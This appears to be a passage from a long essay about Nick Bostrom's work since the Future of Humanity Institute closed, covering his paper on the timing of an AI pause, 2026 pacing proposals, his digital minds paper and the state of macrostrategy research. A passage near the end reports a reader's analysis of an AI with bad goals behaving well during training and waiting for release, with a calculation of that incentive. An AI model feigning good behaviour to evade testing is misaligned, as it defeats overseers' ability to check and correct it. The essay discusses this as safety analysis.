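He agreed in a reply that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. Better cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would too. He thinks current cryonic methods may already be good enough, but hardly anyone uses them. He also hopes that AI will speed up medical research before it reaches superintelligence, which he sees as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

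### Pauses that fail or never end

Bostrom writes that his models do not, on their own, support any particular policy. In practice, a pause would depend on governments and companies that disagree with one another, and he lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Developers may move to less careful countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security could push AI into the armed forces. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly and dangerously once it ends.

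Bostrom worries most about a temporary pause that becomes permanent. In a footnote, he compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer. The decision may also always rest with people who are neither very old nor very ill, and who would personally risk little by waiting.

By a rough calculation, a pause is worth having from the person-affecting stance only if it is very likely to end. If the windfall is as large as Bostrom assumes, a sixteen-month pause cuts a 20% risk to about 10.5%, raising the chance of success from 80% to 89.5%. But a 10% chance that the pause never ends lowers the overall chance of success to about 80.6%, and the deaths that occur during the pause roughly cancel the remaining gain.

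Bostrom therefore still prefers that the leading company pause by using up some of its lead, as he favoured in his paper on the cosmic host. Such a pause needs no new regulator, whereas he fears that a global ban would need oppressive enforcement. But he accepts that the United States and China might usefully agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

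The obvious weakness of his favourite option is that no company may have a long enough lead. He wrote in February 2026 that it was unclear which company was ahead, and that any lead was "a small number of months". A company with a three-month lead cannot take the sixteen-month pause that is often best in his model unless its competitors stop too. Anyone who wants the longer pause therefore has to accept some of the government action that he distrusts.

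One LessWrong reader objected that most of his list describes pauses that failed, and that a failed pause is not an argument against a successful one. The reader thought a serious global pause would have no fixed length and would end when there was broad agreement that it was safe to continue or that the risk was worth taking. This reasonably describes what campaigners want, but it does not answer the worry that a pause could become permanent, since such agreement may never come. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic version of that worry. AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause, so stopping now would probably mean a long AI winter.

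### Whether Bostrom has changed his mind

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking", since *Superintelligence* had urged caution. The tone has changed, but Bostrom has long held that the best time to launch depends on whose interests count. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, first published in 2003, he was already considering whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. *Astronomical Waste*, from the same year, briefly discusses person-affecting views, on which he thought speed could matter a good deal if people now alive might live to enjoy the results.

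*Superintelligence* also distinguishes the impersonal perspective from the person-affecting one. Its last sentence calls the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". According to a reading group's notes on the book, *Superintelligence 27*, the book holds that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed", because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. The timing paper works out in detail a point Bostrom had been making briefly for more than twenty years.

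It also fits his complaint, on his home page, that people mistake papers about one set of premises for his whole view. He told LessWrong readers that his earlier papers on existential risk had also taken a single perspective, the impersonal one, and that nobody should object to his now taking the person-affecting one. He wrote that he would favour a much slower and more cautious pace from this perspective too if people could somehow become safe from ageing and other catastrophes first.

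Still, Bostrom chose to explore the person-affecting stance after spending years on the impersonal one. Habryka offered to bet that Bostrom gives the person-affecting stance a major role and thinks the paper's arguments are strong reasons to accelerate in many cases where the risk is very high. Bostrom did not say how much weight he gives that stance. He had also come to worry more openly that humanity might never build superintelligence, which the impersonal stance would count as a disaster too. His emphasis has probably moved towards speed, but there is little sign that he has dropped any of his earlier principles.

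According to *#2525*, Shortform's summary of Bostrom's July 2026 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Bostrom said that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer. He doubted that companies would slow down voluntarily, given the commercial and military pressure.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The letter aims to make a coordinated slowdown possible, whereas Bostrom assumes in his models that someone can pause and considers how long the pause should last. Reliable ways to check what other developers are doing would make the brief American and Chinese suspension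 he describes more practical. They would also be an early form of the enforcement system he fears, though much milder than a permanent ban would need.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

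That wait is shorter than most pauses in Bostrom's models, but it would come at a similar point, when researchers have a powerful new system to study and have not yet put it to its most dangerous use. If safety improved as fast as Bostrom assumes for the start of his pause, 60 to 90 days would remove about 18% to 26% of the risk, so a 20% risk would fall to between 15% and 16.5%. Even at his high death rate, no more than about 0.6% of people would die in the meantime, so the wait would easily be worth it. A fixed limit also makes the wait less likely to become permanent.

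The main difference is that Amodei's wait would repeat with each much stronger model. Three waits of 90 days would add up to about nine months, the best pause in Bostrom's example where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. But some of that delay might come before AGI, when Bostrom would rather hurry. Whether the two proposals conflict depends on when AGI arrives. If a model that can do most of the work of designing its successor already counts as AGI, Bostrom too would advise slowing down.

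## How much of the old institute's work continues without a university

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was the third working paper Bostrom released after FHI closed, following those on the cosmic host and open global investment. Like them, it takes up questions that he and his colleagues had been asking for years. At FHI, several dozen people from different fields also worked side by side, trained younger researchers, wrote for journals and advised governments. Whether FHI's work continues depends on which of these activities are meant, and on whether activities taken over by other organisations count.

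### Bostrom's writing since April 2024

*Deep Utopia* came out three weeks before FHI closed, so the list of Bostrom's writing since then is short. It includes one older paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), which suggests rules for a society that humans would share with conscious AIs. Bostrom and Shulman wrote it at FHI, but Bostrom lists it as forthcoming in a journal in 2025.

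| Work | Date | Where it appeared | Affiliation given | People thanked by name | Begun at Oxford? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* | First draft 2020, current version 2023 | Bostrom's website; *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art* (forthcoming) | FHI | 45 | Yes |
| *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* | 2024 | Bostrom's website | None | 16 | The main idea dates from 2022 |
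| *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* | July 2025, expanded in August | Bostrom's website, with discussion on LessWrong | None | 26 | No |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* | February 2026 | Bostrom's website and LessWrong | None | 10 | No, but he raised the question in 2003 |

Longterm Wiki's *Nick Bostrom's Homepage*, a copy of the page from March 2026, adds a poem called "Sandcastles".

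Bostrom lists only his web address under his name in the three new papers, not the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Academics nearly always name their institution there, if only because their employers expect the credit. Bostrom apparently doesn't think of the initiative as that kind of institution.

It is unclear whether the digital minds paper has been published. The March 2026 copy of Bostrom's home page lists it as "in" the journal, but a copy from August still lists it as "forthcoming". The page therefore lists at most one journal article published since the closure, and that one is a paper from FHI.

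Bostrom had mostly stopped publishing in journals well before he lost the university, so that loss doesn't by itself explain why his newer papers haven't appeared in them. The last published journal article in his CV is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, from 2019, a year before the faculty froze FHI's hiring. *Hail Mary* in 2014 and *Base Camp* in 2022 also remained working papers, although he was an Oxford professor when he wrote them.

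Three papers since the closure is a modest output. In his last four years at Oxford, Bostrom finished *Deep Utopia*, *Base Camp* and two papers with Shulman, while also running an institute for most of that time. He may have more on the way, since he wrote in March 2026 that he was working on "a couple of things related to AGI governance". In August he joked that keeping up with AI news risked becoming a full-time job. According to Ough, he considers short projects better suited to the present than books, which take years, so *Deep Utopia* may be his last book.

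Bostrom has also kept giving interviews, including to Spencer Greenberg in 2024, Johnathan Bi in 2025 and Joe Rogan in July 2026. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes another, with the London Standard, in which he said the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI. Such interviews reach many more people than a working paper, but they seem mostly to cover ideas he has already written about.

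### Digital minds, a project left over from Oxford

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as a conscious AI or a working copy of a human brain. Bostrom and Shulman start from the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that a system can be conscious if it carries out the right computations, whatever it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently accurate copy of a brain would be conscious, and some AIs with very different designs might be too. In 2023 they thought it was not obvious whether existing AIs were conscious to any degree.

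Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against discrimination. The first is that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon and the other of flesh. The second is that their moral status does not depend on how they came into existence, such as by birth or manufacture. Equal status does not always mean equal treatment, however. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a state to limit the political power of minds copied illegally in huge numbers, because otherwise people would have a reason to make more of them.

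Many of the problems in the paper arise because digital minds can be copied. A country with 50 million voters could gain another 50 million overnight, all loyal to whoever had paid for them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies would have to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who may create minds. A basic income for everyone would need similar regulation, or it would soon run out of money. Requiring workers' consent would not be enough to prevent exploitation, because one unusually obedient worker could agree to bad conditions and then make a million copies of itself, which employers would have strong reasons to hire.

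A digital society's speed could also threaten human security. If it ran a thousand times faster than ours and had a war or revolution every fifty years by its own clocks, humans would live through one about every eighteen days. Bostrom and Shulman infer that humans could be secure only if peace and the protection of property became far more stable than they have ever been.

Bostrom and Shulman also want governments to be able to inspect private computers, since someone could imprison or torture a digital mind there without anybody noticing. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether it has found a crime and then forgets everything else it saw. Owners would have to trust that it really had forgotten, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing its code for everyone to check.

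Some digital minds might have stronger claims than any human. A "super-beneficiary" has stronger interests, for example because it gets far more well-being from the same resources, while a "super-patient" has a higher moral status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) had already examined how such minds could affect the division of resources. One possible compromise would give them 99.99% of the reachable universe and leave humans the rest, still far more than humans have now.

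In *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a critic on LessWrong called the proposals too conservative and too anthropomorphic. The critic imagines a political campaign that trains AIs to argue with voters online. The candidate loses, but the AIs keep posting. The critic argues that framing this as a free speech question overlooks how the AIs differ from humans, because an AI trained entirely for posting might feel silence the way humans feel a lack of air, and that the real mistake was giving it that desire. This is a good argument against using human rights as a template, though Bostrom and Shulman partly anticipated it by advising people to avoid creating minds whose preferences conflict strongly with everyone else's.

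The critic also asks why a successfully aligned AI should get compensation for its services, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, since an AI that wants only what its users want has nothing to spend the money on. That is true of a perfectly aligned AI, but nobody knows how to check that an AI is perfectly aligned. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest storing copies of early AIs so that people could compensate them later. This makes sense as a precaution, and the critic liked it too.

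One of the two replied that readers were looking at "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". They had got bogged down and other things had come up, so they published a working outline instead. The journal version is therefore what remains of a book they gave up while still at FHI. Bostrom has not returned to the subject at length in his new papers. In his paper on timing, he includes digital minds with moral status among the "arcane" matters he sets aside.

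Other people have taken up the subject of digital minds instead. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a digest on the EA Forum, reports that three organisations now run fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience and that researchers have founded two groups, Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, credits researchers like Shulman and Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AIs might deserve moral consideration, and notes that AI welfare is now on Anthropic's agenda. 80,000 Hours is close to the movement it describes, so its account may be generous. Still, FHI's method of starting a subject and leaving it to others seems to have worked here, even though the book failed.

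### One year of FHI's publications

The Future of Humanity Institute's publication list includes at least 18 items dated 2016, two years after *Superintelligence*. They have 26 authors in total, some of whom worked elsewhere.

| | FHI in 2016 | Bostrom's new papers since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 18 | 3 |
| Items with more than one author | 12 | 0 |
| Journal articles | 4 | 0 |
| Papers in conference proceedings | 4 | 0 |
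| Items with Bostrom as an author | 5 | 3 |

The four journals were *Social Epistemology*, *AI & Society*, *Risk Analysis* and *The American Naturalist*. The conference papers were all about AI, including one by Laurent Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong on how to interrupt a learning machine safely. The philosopher Ben Levinstein wrote on how to measure the accuracy of beliefs. Owen Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues worked on pricing the risks of dangerous biological research so that they would count in decisions about it.

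The list makes FHI look a little more productive than it was. The article in *The American Naturalist* is about how biodiversity varies with geography, which has little to do with humanity's long-term future. A paper could also appear twice, as Bostrom's paper on openness in AI does, first as a technical report in 2016 and then as an article in *Global Policy* in 2017.

That example also shows that FHI's reports could become journal articles fairly quickly, although *Racing to the Precipice* took three years. Bostrom's paper on the cosmic host is still a draft after more than two years.

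Most of the difference in volume comes from the 13 items that Bostrom had no part in writing, which an organisation with one known researcher can't replace. Bostrom's own output is a more informative comparison. He was an author of five items in 2016, four of them with co-authors, and now writes about one paper a year, alone. His 2016 co-authors included a political scientist, a mathematician and a computational neuroscientist. A co-author has to be satisfied with an argument before signing it, which is a stricter test than commenting on a draft.

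### Questions, readers and reviewers

Bostrom has kept asking FHI's questions. In the timing paper, he says his calculations help clarify some of the "macrostrategic choices we face". His method has not changed much either. He describes it on his home page as carving off a part of a problem where he can see how to make progress, then returning to see whether other parts have become easier. The timing paper does this openly by considering only the interests of people now alive. One person can work this way almost as well as fifty, as long as others can point out what he has left out.

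Bostrom thanks 33 people by name across the three new papers, and four of them (Max Dalton, Lukas Finnveden, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse) commented on all three. Several of the 33 are old colleagues from FHI. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord read the papers on investment and timing, and Cotton-Barratt read those on the cosmic host and timing.

Bostrom and Shulman thanked a larger and more varied group of 45 readers for comments on the digital minds paper, including academic philosophers such as Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Huemer, the economist Robin Hanson, and AI researchers such as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. They also thanked participants in several seminars where they had presented earlier versions. Only about five of the 45 commented on any of the new papers. This is partly because the subjects are different, but many of the newer readers already work on the future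 of AI and share some of Bostrom's assumptions. An expert in company law or life expectancy might have asked different questions.

Much of the outside criticism now comes from strangers online after a paper is out, and some of it is as careful as a referee's report. The digital minds paper, for instance, suggested giving AIs more reward in use than they came to expect in training, so that their lives would be better than they expected. One reader worried that this would give an AI with bad goals more reason to behave well in training and wait.

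The reader worked out how strong this incentive could be. Suppose the AI values a reward one step later at only *d* times as much as a reward now, and can get at most *M* per step. If its release is *b* steps away, all the rewards after release are worth at most

*M* *d*<sup>*b*</sup>/(1 − *d*)

to it now. With *M* at 1 and *d* at 0.99, that is about 37 if the release is 100 steps away, but only about 0.7 if it is 500 steps away. The reader therefore suggested a long gap between testing an AI for deception and releasing it. This would not help with an AI that cared about the distant future, but it is a specific point that Bostrom and Shulman could use.

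Readers have helped with the timing paper too, by finding a wrong figure in one of its tables. But nobody can make Bostrom respond. Oliver Habryka complained that the paper's abstract didn't make clear that the surgery comparison depended on a person-affecting stance. A journal editor could have refused to print the paper until the abstract was fixed. Bostrom does sometimes revise in response to events or comments, as when he added appendices to the paper on investment within a month, but he decides when.

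Philosophers have reviewed and criticised *Deep Utopia* in print. The known responses to the three working papers are mostly forum posts, blogs and magazine pieces such as Mindplex's. Some of these are serious, particularly the long essay on the cosmic host, but they do not show that the papers have entered academic debate. How often scholars have cited the papers is unknown. The papers on investment and timing are also recent, and philosophy journals are slow to publish.

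It is also not known whether any official has used them. Dario Amodei's proposed waits resemble Bostrom's pause before launch, but two people worried about the same problem could easily have reached similar ideas independently.

### What Oxford supplied and what it cost

FHI used its university's power to award degrees to bring in young people. It had a scholarship for doctoral students, a summer programme for undergraduates and the Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led. Ough writes that Owain Evans worked with two of the research scholars on a test of whether AI models tell the truth, which major developers still use. Ough also writes that Leike, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its answers and became standard for large language models.

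The initiative has no known programme of this kind. Young people who want to learn macrostrategy can instead apply for fellowships elsewhere, including one in the MATS programme, which has a stream run by the research group Forethought. 80,000 Hours advises that only people who want to work in academia need a doctorate. A fellowship is quicker than a degree and open to more kinds of people, but it may leave them with fewer alternatives if funding for macrostrategy runs out.

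FHI also gave people from different fields a reason to talk to one another. Its main office had a central room surrounded by whiteboards, where researchers sketched anything from solutions to AI safety to the course of an interstellar war. 80,000 Hours warns that people who do macrostrategy independently usually get less feedback and have fewer ways to influence anyone. Bostrom is well enough known to avoid the worst of these problems, and he may have depended on conversations at the office less than his colleagues did. Tanya Singh, who worked at FHI for five years and was his assistant for a time, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times.

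Oxford's name probably helped with governments, because an official can invite an Oxford researcher without having to explain who they are. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, and several of his colleagues presented their work to the British parliament. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to a major report that called for AI regulation and new international institutions. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted him at the General Assembly in 2021. FHI's biosecurity researchers also sent evidence to a parliamentary committee and drew up a proposal for a national institute for biological security. The university's effect is hard to separate from the effects of Ord's popular book and the pandemic.

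Bostrom still benefits from his association with FHI, and because people remember it, he has less need of a new institution's prestige. Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, online by February 2026, introduces him as a founding director of FHI and doesn't mention his current post.

In return, FHI had to put up with the freezes and the paperwork, and fit new staff into the university's pay scales, though some could have earned far more elsewhere. Bostrom complained to Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and then, forty years later, hiring a replacement. He wanted to change direction much faster.

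These rules mostly hindered hiring, spending grants and working with outsiders. They interfered much less with writing papers alone and posting them on a personal website, which Bostrom already did at Oxford. Leaving has presumably given him more time and peace of mind. But the initiative has not visibly used its freedom to recruit quickly or start the kind of joint projects that the faculty obstructed, probably because it has never had the money.

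### A programme, an office or a field

One argument that the initiative carries on the core of FHI's programme is that many of the institute's best-known ideas were Bostrom's, including existential risk, crucial considerations and the vulnerable world hypothesis. He is still producing new ones, on subjects ranging from the cosmic host to share ownership, and no department can tell him to stop. His known grants do not tie him to a particular project, whereas in FHI's early days the reinsurance company Amlin paid for part of its work and required staff to research insurance in return. If macrostrategy depends mainly on one exceptional person noticing what everyone else has missed, Bostrom may need only an assistant and a quiet place to work to continue it.

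This is a fair description of how Bostrom works but not of how FHI worked. Allan Dafoe's work on AI governance and the biosecurity team's work on pandemics were central to its programme, and Bostrom could not have done either alone. The institute also had to persuade able people to spend years on a subject before anyone else took it seriously. Nothing suggests that the initiative does this for anyone except Bostrom.

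The view that the initiative is a support office for one thinker therefore fits the evidence better. It explains why Bostrom leaves the initiative's name off his papers, and why two of them mention its director, Toby Newberry, only for commenting on a draft. 80,000 Hours leaves the initiative off its list of organisations where people might do macrostrategy, and recommends Bostrom separately as an independent researcher. There is nothing wrong with such an office, since philosophers have rarely needed an institute to write, and paying for a few staff is a cheap way to help an influential one produce more. But the initiative would then be continuing only Bostrom's own work at FHI, and the rest of the institute's work would have to continue elsewhere or end.

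Bostrom seems to think the institute's work continues elsewhere. He writes that there is now much broader support for the kind of work FHI was meant to make possible, "so the institute essentially served its purpose". The remark may be partly a consolation, since he makes it just after blaming the faculty for strangling FHI, but he has good reason to make it. 80,000 Hours lists eleven organisations that do at least some macrostrategy, from research groups to grantmakers. Ord now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Sandberg has joined a new centre for research on the long-term future, and the engineer Eric Drexler continues to write about AI strategy.

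80,000 Hours calls Forethought the clearest example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. Unlike the initiative, it has several researchers who publish under its name. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) covers ten challenges that very rapid AI progress might bring, including digital minds and the governance of space. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a six-part series published less than five months later, is about how to make the future very good and not merely survivable. Forethought published both on its own website, which is closer to how Bostrom publishes than to how a university department does. Three of its researchers, Moorhouse, Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, have commented on Bostrom's recent drafts, and Moorhouse is a former FHI research scholar.

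The new field may not be much larger than the old institute. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI, while FHI had about fifty staff at its peak. The two figures cover different things, since FHI's staff included administrators and biologists, and many more people now work on AI safety and governance in general. But 80,000 Hours also says there are very few dedicated organisations and wishes it had more jobs to advertise.

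Oxford's philosophy faculty has lost more of this work since FHI closed, because the Global Priorities Institute has also shut down. That institute had seemed to show that a more conventional one could survive there. The research that remains elsewhere is mostly about AI, partly because 80,000 Hours and others consider it increasingly difficult to think seriously about the long-term future without considering AI. FHI came to a similar view, but it also employed people to study vaccines, the accuracy of beliefs and the apparent absence of aliens. At a gathering in an Oxford pub that the staff called FHI's wake, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right.
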